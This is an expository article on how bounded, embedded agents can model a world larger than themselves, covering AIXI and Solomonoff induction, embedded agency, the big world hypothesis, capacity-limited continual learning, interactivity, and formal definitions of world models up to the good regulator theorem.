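# How a bounded agent can model a world larger than itself: formal theories of representation and abstraction

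## Why an agent inside the world cannot model it in full

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a person. To choose well, an agent usually relies on a world model, an internal structure it uses to compute what is likely to happen under different actions. People and machines are bounded agents, with finite memory and computation. They are also embedded agents, meaning that they are physical parts of the world they model and act on. Their models therefore leave out most of that world, whereas the standard mathematical theories of choice allow an agent to consider every way the world could be and work out every consequence. Formal theories of representation and abstraction concern how small a partial model can be, what it can omit without harm, and how an agent can learn one when none of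 its hypotheses is exactly true.

### The agent outside its environment

The simplest classical setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the past information relevant to predicting the future. For example, in backgammon against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the current position and the player's move determine the odds of each next position, regardless of how the game got there.

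Often the agent cannot see the state and receives only a signal that depends on it, a condition called partial observability. A poker player, for example, sees the bets but not the other players' hands. The agent can keep a belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given its past actions and observations. If an opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and raises twice as often with a strong one, then after a raise the player's belief state assigns probability two thirds to a strong hand and one third to a weak one.

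That calculation needs known probabilities. An agent that does not know how its environment works needs a prior, which gives a probability to each way the environment might work, before any evidence comes in. The most complete theoretical answer is AIXI, a mathematical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines sequential decision theory with a prior that Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s.

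Solomonoff's prior favours simple hypotheses, and the measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. Fix a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it:

$$K(x) = \min_p\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost always needs a program of about a million bits. Changing $U$ changes $K$ by at most a constant. No algorithm computes $K$ exactly, but an algorithm can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs.

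Now feed $U$ a random program, bit by bit, from fair coin flips. A particular program of length $\ell$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior for a string $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Suppose a 10-bit program prints 0101… forever, and a 13-bit program prints the same first hundred digits and then only zeros. After a hundred digits, both programs fit the data, and the shorter one has $2^3 = 8$ times the prior weight of the longer. Both print 0 as the 101st digit, so the 102nd is the first that can rule one of them out.

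In the fuller account that Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gave of the theory, the payoff is a bound on error. For any computable sequence, let $\xi_t$ be the probability that the prior gives to the correct digit at time $t$, given the digits before it. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\xi_t)^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(x_{1:\infty})$$

If the shortest program for the sequence has 10 bits, the right-hand side is about 3.5. The predictor can therefore give the correct digit a probability below 1/2 at most 13 times, however long the sequence runs. A similar bound holds when the data come from any computable probability distribution. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) accordingly presents Solomonoff's scheme as a universal but incomputable solution to passive prediction.

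AIXI adds actions. In each cycle the agent sends an action $a$, and the environment returns an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. The agent's lifetime is $m$ cycles, and at cycle $k$ it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The innermost sum adds up the weights of every environment program $q$ that would output these observations and rewards given these actions, which excludes any program that contradicts the history. The square bracket contains the reward still to come. In the alternating sums and maxima, the sums average over what the environment might return, and the maxima select the best action at each later step. The outermost maximum gives the current action.

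Hutter notes that no acting agent can have loss bounds like those for prediction, so the guarantees for action are weaker. He shows that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and strictly better in at least one. He also states, as a claim and not a theorem, that AIXI is universally optimal. He describes a computable variant, AIXI*tl*, which outperforms every agent with program length at most $l$ and computing time at most $t$. Its own computing time is of the order $t\cdot 2^l$, which for 100-bit competitors is about $10^{30}$ times the time allowed to any one of them.

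### What changes when the agent is inside

AIXI considers computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so the gap between them is more than a difference in how much computation they need. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI therefore falls outside AIXI's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but cannot be rewritten by the game.

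Wyeth and Hutter also examined the most direct fix, which is to use one Solomonoff prior over the whole history of actions and observations, so that the agent predicts its own actions too. Their counterexample is a simple environment that returns the bit the agent has just sent. For some sequences of actions, the probability of the correct reply does not converge to 1. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether an agent using this prior would ever choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities sum to one restores learning in deterministic environments. Whether it also does so in stochastic environments is an open problem.

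*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the general argument by contrasting Alexei, who plays a video game from outside, with Emmy, who lives in the world she acts on. An agent larger than its environment, like Alexei, can hold an exact model of it and think through the consequences of every course of action. If it is unsure which environment it is in, it can hold an exact model of each candidate. Emmy can't do any of this, at least not straightforwardly, because an exact model of her world would include an exact model of her, which alone would be as big as she is.

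A short program can generate an enormous world, so an agent might conceivably store an exact model of its world in a small corner of its memory, in the form of the true laws of physics and the initial conditions. Demski and Garrabrant grant this point. Such an agent would have the right hypothesis but could not run it, because most of its consequences would take far more computation than the agent has. The model would therefore be nearly useless for choosing actions. Limited computation is thus a problem even for an agent that knows the laws, in addition to the limited memory that prevents it from storing a detailed picture of the world's current state.

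### The requirements for an embedded world model

Demski and Garrabrant derive from this a list of problems that a theory of embedded world models has to solve. These problems are good tests for any proposal.

An agent inside the world has to learn without realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent gives positive probability. Bayesian learning works by ruling out false hypotheses. If the agent is too small to store a true one, it has no true hypothesis to converge on, and its beliefs can shift back and forth between false ones forever.

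An embedded agent also needs to handle logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things it already knows. Probability theory cannot represent this, because a coherent probability distribution gives every logical truth probability 1. The statistician Leonard Savage described the problem in a 1967 draft, excerpted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. To follow the theory, someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would first have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any theory that accounted for the effort of thinking would run into paradox, but he could not prove it. It also follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so a computable agent's prior over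 mathematics contains no correct hypothesis.

An agent that cannot track particles needs high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs. It needs several, at different levels of detail, and some way to decide when a coarse model will do and when to move to a finer one. The levels will not match perfectly, and a contradiction between them may be harmless approximation or a sign that one of the models is wrong. Ordinary probabilistic reasoning gives little help in telling which. A reader of *Embedded World-Models*, an online version of the same argument, added that the models need not be ordered from coarse to fine. One model may group people into families and another into organisations, and neither is finer than the other.

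Models also change, and a model's ontology, the set of things it treats as existing, can change with it. If a designer defines a machine's goal in terms of the objects of classical mechanics, and the machine then adopts a theory without those objects, it is unclear what the machine should pursue. Demski and Garrabrant observe that human values mostly survive such changes because people value things that exist only in high-level models. For example, people still cared about their children after physicists discovered quarks. Demski and Garrabrant also want to know what happens to values when the high-level models themselves change.

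The last requirement is that the model include the agent itself, with its own reasoning and the possibility that the world contains copies of it. AIXI models a world that takes an agent's actions as input from outside, but Emmy is part of her world, so it has no such input.

### Bounded rationality and the use of ideals

Concern about the reasoner's limits began in economics, before AIXI. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed replacing "economic man", who knows his options and computes the best one, with a chooser of limited knowledge and ability, an idea he later called bounded rationality. He counted limits on computation among the constraints of a decision problem, so part of the "environment" may lie inside the organism. In his account, the organism also deliberately simplifies its model of the situation until the model is within its computing capacity.

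Simon's main simplification was to divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and to search only until he found a satisfactory one, a strategy now known as satisficing. He tried the method on two middle-game chess positions. Eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ variations, but he needed to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a clearly won position and then checked whether some move forced it. This reduction depends on players being able to recognise a good share of won positions as won.

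Simon's example of a house sale shows a difficulty with treating bounded rationality as optimisation that accounts for the effort of thinking, as many economists have done. A seller receives offers day by day and has to set the lowest price to accept. The best price for today equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing optimally from tomorrow on. Suppose each day brings one offer, equally likely to be \$12,000 or \$18,000, and the house must be sold by the third day. Waiting for the last day is worth \$15,000 on average, so that is the lowest price to accept on day two. The lowest price to accept on day one is then the average of \$18,000 and \$15,000, or \$16,500. The arithmetic is easy, but it requires the probabilities of all future offers, whereas acting on a price already set only requires comparing each offer with it. A seller who does not know the probabilities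 starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

A theory of ideal reasoning therefore specifies which beliefs or choices would be best if thinking took no time or effort, while a theory of good reasoning under limits compares procedures that a given agent could run, taking into account the time and effort each requires. Under the second kind of theory, leaving Savage's digit of π uncomputed may be the better choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar distinction with arithmetic, where Peano's axioms set the standard for correct sums but are not advice on how to teach a child to add.

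Demski and Garrabrant do not think it counts against an ideal that nobody can run it. They imagine a programmer who complains that an abstract model is intractable, and a theorist who replies that the model is meant to explain something that tractable systems also exhibit. They side with the theorist. AIXI succeeds by Bayesian updating over a set of hypotheses that contains the truth, so it can help explain agents that do roughly the same with a roughly adequate set. They object to AIXI because embedded agents also face problems of a different kind, which a closer approximation to AIXI does not address.

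A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* went further and doubted that ideals of this type can guide bounded agents at all. Solomonoff's scheme searches over all computable strategies, and that search is not itself computable. Any averaging over models that a real machine can do already happens inside one of the programs being searched, so the ideal adds only what no machine can do. Another commenter answered with the example of chess. Minimax, which searches the whole tree of possible moves, takes far too much computation to run, yet a search to limited depth with a rough evaluation of the positions it reaches plays quite well. The first commenter replied that many procedures approach the same optimum in the limit, as many series converge to π, and that some of those procedures perform very poorly when cut short, so being a truncated ideal does not explain why a procedure works.

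The chess example shows that an ideal can suggest a good design, but chess is a favourable case because the rules are known, the whole position is visible, and the player is not one of the pieces. The only problem on Demski and Garrabrant's list that chess poses is a shortage of computation, which limited search can handle. Even then, the ideal, minimax, does not supply the rough evaluation that limited search depends on.

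### Measuring what a model leaves out

To compare partial models one needs a measure of what they lose, and most of the theories take theirs from information theory. The entropy of a random quantity $X$ is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A roll of a fair eight-sided die, $X$, has an entropy $H(X)$ of 3 bits. Conditional entropy, $H(X|Y)$, is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known. If an agent remembers only whether the roll was odd or even, four equally likely faces remain, so the conditional entropy is 2 bits. Mutual information is the difference, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, so the agent has kept 1 of the 3 bits.

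Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the cost of a wrong model. If outcomes follow the distribution $P$ and the agent predicts with $Q$, the divergence is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

If an eight-sided die is loaded so that it shows only four of its faces, equally often, an agent that believes the die is fair loses 1 bit per roll. If the die is fair but the agent expects only those four faces, the divergence is infinite, because the agent has given probability zero to something that will happen.

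Solomonoff's result bounds this quantity. His prior gives every computable distribution $\mu$ a weight of about $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so the divergence of the prior from $\mu$, summed over the entire future, is at most about $K(\mu)$ bits. If the world's distribution is not computable, $K(\mu)$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

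## What it means for the world to be larger than the agent

A world can be larger than an agent in at least four senses. It can have more possible states than the agent. Its shortest description, whose length is its Kolmogorov complexity, can be longer than the agent's. Predicting it can take more computation than the agent can run. It can also contain the agent as a part. The physical world contains every physical agent and has more possible states than any of them, but nobody knows whether its shortest description is long.

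The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway published in 1970, helps to distinguish these senses. It consists of an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The starting pattern determines every later one.

Conway's Game of Life can be a very small world when measured by description length. Its rules take two sentences, so if the starting pattern is also simple, an exact model fits in a few hundred bytes. But the number of possible states is unlimited, because a pattern can have any finite number of live cells. An agent built from 100 cells has at most $2^{100}$ internal states, so it cannot have a separate one for each of the $2^{101}$ possible arrangements of 101 cells around it.

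Prediction in Life can also take unlimited computation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses Life as an example of a world in which some patterns act as universal computers. No algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, and for the same reason none can determine for every starting pattern whether it will die out. There is no general shortcut that avoids running the pattern step by step. An agent inside Life would be at a disadvantage in doing so, because each step of its reasoning could take several steps of the world.

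A world can have a shorter description than an agent it contains, so containment does not imply all three of the other senses. For example, a very short program can print every string of 1,000 bits, one after another. Almost every string on the list needs a description of nearly 1,000 bits, because the description has to single it out from all the others. Similarly, a Life world with a simple starting pattern could come to contain an agent that takes more bits to describe than the whole world does. That agent could store an exact model of its world. To find itself in the model, however, it would need to know its location, and specifying the location could take about as many bits as describing the agent directly.

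A related objection applies to the argument in *Embedded World-Models* that an exact self-model would be as big as the whole agent. This is true of a model that represents each part of the agent with a separate part of its own. But some programs print their own source code, so a self-description can be complete without being a part-by-part copy. Predicting one's own choices from such a description raises paradoxes, but that is a different problem. An agent contained in the world does have fewer possible states than the world. As long as the rest of the world has more parts than the agent, some differences in the world will not change the agent's internal state.

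### The big world hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, this topic is called the big world hypothesis. Khurram Javed presented the hypothesis in a talk in March 2023, and he and Richard Sutton set it out in a 2024 workshop paper. According to a summary of the talk by Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent for many problems. Even with unlimited data, the agent could not represent the optimal policy, which is the best rule for choosing actions, or the optimal value function, which gives the reward to expect from each situation. It should therefore keep adjusting an approximate solution to suit recent experience, which is called tracking, whereas a larger agent could converge on a final solution.

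The hypothesis applies only when good performance depends on more of the world than the agent can hold. It doesn't apply, for example, to an agent in an infinite Life world whose only task is to report whether one nearby cell is live, because that task needs a single bit of memory. In economics, Leung's *Learning in a Small/Big World* likewise studies how the best way to learn with bounded memory depends on both the complexity of the problem and the ability of the learner.

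### Tracking a moving quantity

A small example shows what an agent can gain by tracking. Suppose that a quantity changes at each step by a random amount with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the agent reads it with an error of variance 2. The agent stores one number, its estimate $m$, and after each reading $y$ it moves the estimate halfway towards the reading:

$$m \leftarrow m + \tfrac{1}{2}(y - m)$$

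Let $P$ be the variance of the estimate's error. The quantity's next move raises this to $P+1$. The update then halves the old error and adds half of the reading's error, and halving an error divides its variance by four:

$$P_{\text{new}} = \tfrac{1}{4}(P+1) + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 2 = \frac{P+3}{4}$$

The variance settles at $P = 1$. Relying on the latest reading alone would give 2, and moving only a tenth of the way towards each reading would give about 4.4.

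Now suppose that another agent uses the average of all its readings so far. Averaging removes almost all of the reading error, but the old readings are of a quantity that has since moved. After $n$ readings, the variance of this agent's error is

$$\frac{(n-1)(2n-1)}{6n} + \frac{2}{n}$$

which is roughly $n/3$. After 300 steps it is 99.5, and it keeps growing. If the quantity never moved, the average would be the better choice. Its error variance after 300 readings would be 0.007, while the halfway rule would never get below 2/3.

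In this example, the reason to track is that the world changes, whereas according to the big world hypothesis, it is that the agent is small. The two agents don't differ because of memory limits. The running average needs only two stored numbers, the average and a count, and even an agent with unlimited memory would use the halfway rule in the long run, because the Kalman filter, the optimal method for problems of this type, converges to that rule here.

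An agent whose model has room for only part of the world's rules may have to keep learning even if those rules never change. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, building on a 2007 paper by Sutton, Koop and Silver. They describe an agent that predicts electricity prices, which follow a different fixed pattern in each of two seasons. An agent with room for both patterns can stop learning once it knows them, but an agent with room for only one does best to relearn the current pattern each time the season changes. If a season lasts 180 days and relearning takes 10, the smaller agent predicts well on 170 days of each season. If it stopped learning after its first season, it would predict well only half the time.

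### Explicit limits on capacity

To study such agents mathematically, researchers have to define the limit. Kumar and colleagues look for the highest long-run average reward an agent can earn with a fixed amount of computation per step. The agent cannot reread its whole history at each step, so it acts on an agent state, a summary that it updates from the previous summary, its latest action and the new observation. The agent's information capacity is the maximum entropy this state can have. An agent with fixed capacity cannot store even a plain average exactly forever. After $n$ coin flips, the proportion of heads can take $n+1$ values, so storing it takes up to about 10 bits after a thousand flips and 20 after a million.

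Under this objective, forgetting does no harm if the information will never be useful again, and little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. The electricity agent will predict poorly for ten days every season, so its regret, the shortfall against an agent that knows both patterns, never fades.

The objective has two gaps. An agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps has the same long-run average reward as one that does not. A limit on computation also does not limit memory, since an agent could store everything and consult a small sample of it at each step. Kumar and colleagues answer that a larger memory takes more computation to search, so in practical designs a limit on computation effectively limits memory too.

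*Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2025) solves the tracking problem when the mutual information between the agent's state and its history is capped at $B$ bits. For a single quantity, the best agent takes the Kalman filter's estimate, shrinks it slightly and mixes it with noise. By a standard formula from rate-distortion theory, the cap adds $4^{-B}V$ to the error variance, where $V$ is the variance of the Kalman filter's estimate. In the example above, $V$ keeps growing because the quantity wanders further and further from its starting point. If the starting point is known, $V$ is about 299 after 300 steps, and an agent with 5 bits has an error variance of about 1.3 instead of 1. After 10,000 steps its error variance is about 10.8. An agent that stores "one number" can therefore keep its error variance at 1 only if that number can have more and more digits.

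The solution also shows how to divide capacity between several quantities. Suppose the unblurred estimates of two independent quantities have variances of 16 and 1. An agent with two bits of capacity should use both on the more variable quantity and ignore the other.

All these results limit the agent, and they leave open how much the size of the world matters for learning. Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, proved a guarantee in which it does not appear. Their agent uses a fixed rule to sort histories into a finite number of agent states. It learns by trial and error how valuable each action is in each agent state, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Histories that call for different actions may end up in the same agent state, and the distortion $\Delta$ measures how much this matters. It is the largest difference in an action's optimal value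 between two histories that the agent cannot tell apart, over all sufficiently long planning horizons. If $r_*$ is the best possible average reward per step and $r_{\text{agent}}$ is what the agent earns in the long run, then

$$r_* - r_{\text{agent}} \le 4\Delta$$

The bound requires that the agent be able to assess the average reward of the best policy based on agent states in a finite time. In some environments, no policy based on those states can come closer to the optimum than $\Delta$, so the agent's distance from the optimum is at most four times the smallest achievable. The time the agent needs depends on the number of agent states and actions and on how long it takes to assess the best policy it can represent, but not on the number of states in the world.

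Dong and colleagues illustrate this with a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs \$0.50, while slow service is free and has an even chance of finishing at each step. The arrival rate depends on the longest of the last dozen service times, so slow service damages the station's reputation. The agent state records only whether a customer is present. In 200 simulated runs, the agent still learned to earn more than it would by always using slow service. Two simpler agents never gave up slow service. One assumed that the arrival rate would stay the same. The other considered small increases in the share of fast service, which do little for a reputation that depends on the slowest of the last twelve services.

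The strength of the guarantee depends on the rule for sorting histories, which the designer has to choose in advance. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound rules nothing out if the distortion is more than a quarter. The agent also keeps a clock and a count of how often it has tried each action. Both grow forever, so strictly speaking its memory is not bounded.

### A limit that comes from being inside the world

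Lewandowski and colleagues consider explicit limits somewhat arbitrary and point out that information capacity is hard to measure or enforce outside simple cases. Such limits can also make it harder to improve an agent by increasing its size, which has been a major source of progress in machine learning. In their construction, the agent is limited because it is inside the world, and it remains limited however large it becomes.

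They start with a "universal-local environment", a generalisation of the Game of Life. Its state assigns a symbol to each of infinitely many places, all but finitely many of which are blank. "Universal" means the environment can run any program, and therefore any agent that a computer could run. "Local" means every place follows the same rule, and its next symbol depends only on its current symbol and those in a finite neighbourhood.

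The boundary of a region is the set of places outside it whose symbols one needs to know, along with the region's own, to predict the region a given number of steps ahead. For one cell in Life and one step, the boundary is the cell's 8 neighbours. For two steps, it is the other 24 cells of the 5-by-5 square centred on that cell, because influence travels at most one cell per step. A 10-by-10 block has a boundary of 44 cells for one step and 800 cells for ten.

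An embedded automaton is a finite part of this environment that acts as an agent. It has internal cells, input cells and output cells, along with one rule that updates the internal cells and another that sets the output. Both rules are the laws of the environment applied to those cells. If the boundary of the internal cells is exactly the input cells for some number of steps, then during those steps the outside can affect the agent's internal state only through its input. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is in the same position as one facing a partially observable Markov decision process. The input cells provide its observations, the output cells are its actions, and the environment as a whole is the hidden state.

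The hidden state can take infinitely many values, but the agent has only finitely many internal states. If its input stays constant, the agent must eventually return to an earlier internal state and repeat itself, so it cannot produce some sequences of behaviour. Adding cells to the agent delays the repetition but cannot prevent it.

This result combines containment with the number of states, since a finite region of an unbounded world always has fewer states than the world. It also restores a clean boundary between agent and environment, like the one in AIXI. Because the boundary encloses a fixed set of cells, the definition does not cover agents that move. For example, a glider, a Life pattern of five live cells that travels across the grid, would soon leave any such set.

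### Interactivity

Being smaller than the world does not by itself give an agent a reason to keep learning, as the agent that reports on one cell shows. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore add an objective, which they call interactivity. Let $b_{\text{past}}$ be the record of the agent's inputs and outputs so far, and $b_{\text{future}}$ the record of the next $T$ steps. Interactivity is

$$I_T = K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}})$$

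The last term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future record when given the past one. With constant input, an agent that always repeats the same action has interactivity near zero, because its future is simple with or without the past. An agent that chooses by flipping coins also scores near zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. Interactivity is high when future behaviour is complex in itself but predictable from the past.

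Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible interactivity is at most its capacity and at least some fraction of it, give or take a constant. They also propose, in what they call a speculative thesis, that interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour. An agent that stores 1,000 random bits and outputs them in a loop counts against this thesis, because it never adapts to anything, yet its interactivity is close to the maximum for its storage. Its next 1,000 bits have a complexity of about 1,000 on their own, but almost none given the past.

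Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so the practical version uses prediction error instead. A predictor forecasts the agent's future behaviour and keeps learning, while a copy of it stays frozen. Interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error over the next $T$ steps minus the learning predictor's. The loop of random bits therefore has zero interactivity once the predictor has learned it.

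For this version, Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's finite capacity limits its score and that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) had proposed these two conditions for test environments that imitate a big world. The result about learning follows almost directly from the definition, because a predictor that stops learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy and therefore scores zero. Since the objective rewards improvement through learning, the agent would have to keep learning in a world of any size.

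The experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues has no outside world. The agent observes only its own last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and a neural network turns this into the next action. At each step, the algorithm simulates 10 actions ahead, measures their interactivity with a linear predictor, adjusts the network to increase that interactivity, and then takes one action. The experiment compares deep linear networks with deep ReLU networks, all with at most four layers. ReLU units set negative values to zero, which allows a network to compute nonlinear functions.

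The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear network sustained its interactivity by producing actions that resembled a shifting wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow the wave briefly, but only a predictor that kept learning could follow it for long. Widening the linear network increased its interactivity slightly, and deepening it increased its interactivity a lot, with larger oscillations. Lewandowski and colleagues plotted these scores without stating their values and did not test for significance.

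The comparison may not be entirely fair to nonlinear networks. Adjusting a four-layer network through 10 simulated steps is like training a network 40 layers deep, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability could partly explain the gap. A linear predictor may also suit the actions of a linear network better than those of a nonlinear one. Depth helped the linear networks even though stacking linear layers does not enlarge the set of functions a network can compute. The paper's explanation is that the larger network can change its function more quickly.

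Maximising interactivity conflicts with many ordinary tasks. The service station earns the most profit by serving every customer fast. Each step is then the same as the last, with one customer leaving and another arriving, so interactivity is close to zero. To increase it, the agent would have to vary its service and lose money. Likewise, if the drifting quantity in the tracking example stopped changing, a good agent would settle on its value, and its interactivity would fall.

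Lewandowski and colleagues propose more modest uses for interactivity, as a test of learning algorithms or as an extra reward that encourages an agent to explore. They also speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour at or below that level, including behaviour that earns the most reward. If they are right, interactivity would be good evidence of an ability to learn, even though it is a poor goal. The loop of random bits is a counterexample for the version based on Kolmogorov complexity, since it sustains a high score but cannot learn. The claim could still be true for the version based on prediction error, but the experiment did not test it because the networks had no other task to learn.

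## What counts as a world model, and whether competence requires one

An agent too small to copy its world could use a partial model or act without any model. Telling these cases apart requires a test of whether a physical state inside the agent models something outside it. An old-fashioned thermostat is a borderline case. Its metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating when the temperature falls below 20 °C. The strip's position tracks the room's temperature, but it seems generous to call it a model of the room.

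### Three definitions of a model

One definition requires a structure-preserving map between the world and the model. Suppose the world moves from state $w$ to $T(w)$ at each step, and the internal state moves from $m$ to $t(m)$. A map $f$ from world states to internal states preserves structure if, for every $w$,

$$f(T(w)) = t(f(w))$$

The result is the same whether the world takes a step and its new state is translated into the model, or its old state is translated and the model takes the step. A 12-hour clock is a model of the Earth's rotation in this sense, even though it doesn't distinguish morning from evening. The thermostat fails the test because its strip doesn't change by itself. If the strip were perfectly insulated, it would stay where it was while the room kept cooling.

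A weaker definition requires only that an observer can decode information about the world from the internal state. Machine learning researchers often test this by training a small program, called a probe, to use a neural network's activity to predict some feature of the world, such as the position in a board game. The thermostat passes, since its strip reveals one bit about the temperature. Tree rings also pass, since they reveal past rainfall, although we have no reason to think that trees use them to predict rain. Successful decoding may also depend heavily on the decoder. A clever enough program can work out the final position of a chess game from a list of the moves, although the list contains no picture of the board. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that a trained probe can leave it unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe,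 or in the two together.

A third definition treats internal states as beliefs. This idea is central to active inference, a theory of the brain and behaviour in which a physical system's internal states represent probability distributions over the outside world. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) began a general theory of when this interpretation is appropriate. It covers Bayesian inference and Bayesian filtering, which updates beliefs about a hidden state that may be changing.

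They state their definitions in category theory, but the basic requirement is simple. Suppose a system in state $m$ moves to state $u(m,o)$ when it receives input $o$. An interpreter supplies a map that assigns each internal state $m$ a belief $\psi_m$ about the hidden state $h$. The interpreter also supplies a hypothesis about the world, $\kappa(h',o\,|\,h)$, which is the probability that hidden state $h$ changes to $h'$ and produces input $o$. The interpretation is consistent if, for every input that it considers possible,

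$$\psi_{u(m,o)}(h') = \frac{\sum_h \psi_m(h)\,\kappa(h',o\,|\,h)}{\sum_{h,h''}\psi_m(h)\,\kappa(h'',o\,|\,h)}$$

The left-hand side is the belief assigned to the state the system enters after input $o$, and the right-hand side is the belief that Bayes' rule produces from $\psi_m$ after the same input.

For example, suppose a coin lands on one side two thirds of the time, and that side is equally likely to be heads or tails. A counter starts at 0, goes up by one when the coin lands heads and goes down by one when it lands tails. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads and each tail halves them, so a count of $k$ corresponds to odds of $2^k$ to 1. A count of 2 corresponds to a belief of 4/5 that the coin favours heads. Another head moves the count to 3 and the belief to 8/9, as Bayes' rule requires.

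The same counter also has a consistent interpretation in which the favoured side comes up three quarters of the time and the odds are $3^k$ to 1. Its mechanism fits both interpretations equally well. A counter that cannot go above 10 fits neither, because another head at 10 leaves the count unchanged when the odds should rise. If every coin under consideration can land either way, this limited counter can be consistently interpreted as tracking a fixed coin only by assigning it beliefs that never change. Exact consistency is therefore hard for agents with finite memory to achieve, even when they come very close to Bayesian reasoning.

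The thermostat, however, passes the test. One position of the strip can represent certainty that the room is below 20 °C, and the other certainty that it is not. Each reading shows which is true, so the beliefs always update correctly, whatever probabilities the interpreter assumes for the room warming or cooling. The interpretation therefore gives the thermostat a belief about the present but no particular expectation about the future.

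### Finding a model in anything

All three definitions are too permissive if the interpreter can choose any map. A rock cooling overnight is in a slightly different state every second. Someone with a complete record of last night's weather could pair the rock's state at each second with the weather at that second. Over that night, the pairing preserves structure and lets an observer decode the weather from the rock. It also gives the rock a consistent Bayesian interpretation, which always assigns it certainty about the current weather and an expectation of exactly the recorded sequence.

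If someone uses a record of the night's weather to map a sheltered rock's states to that weather, all the information about the weather is in the map. The rock would have gone through the same states on a stormier night. We can rule out this example by requiring the interpreter to fix the map before seeing how events turn out, and requiring the map to hold across the different courses events could take. Unrestricted maps between causal models cause similar problems.

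The restrictions do not exclude trivial interpretations. Any system has a consistent Bayesian interpretation in which its inputs are unrelated to the hidden state and its belief never changes. A useful definition must therefore also require some content. In reinforcement learning, a world model usually predicts the next state from the current state and the action, and Richens and colleagues use the term for any approximation of the transition probabilities with bounded error. The thermostat does its job without making such predictions, which raises the question of when success requires a model.

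### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their regulator receives the state $S$ of a system and produces a response $R$, and $S$ and $R$ together determine an outcome $Z$. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of $Z$, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

The theorem shows that the simplest regulator of this type is deterministic, meaning that $R$ is a function of $S$. Suppose $S$ is a fair coin flip, and the outcome is 0 if the response matches the coin and 1 if it doesn't. A regulator that matches the coin three quarters of the time leaves an outcome entropy of about 0.81 bits, while one that always matches it leaves none. Randomising between responses never achieves a lower entropy than the best deterministic choice, and it is unnecessary when the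 responses lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby called the regulator a model because it maps each state of the system to a response.

That map may be constant, as Richens and colleagues point out. If $S$ and $R$ can each be 0 or 1 and the outcome is their product, a regulator that always responds with 0 is perfect, even though it ignores the system. The theorem also judges regulators by how predictable the outcome is, not by whether it is desirable, so a thermostat that reliably kept the room at −10 °C would count as a good regulator. And since the regulator sees $S$ directly, it never has to infer anything.

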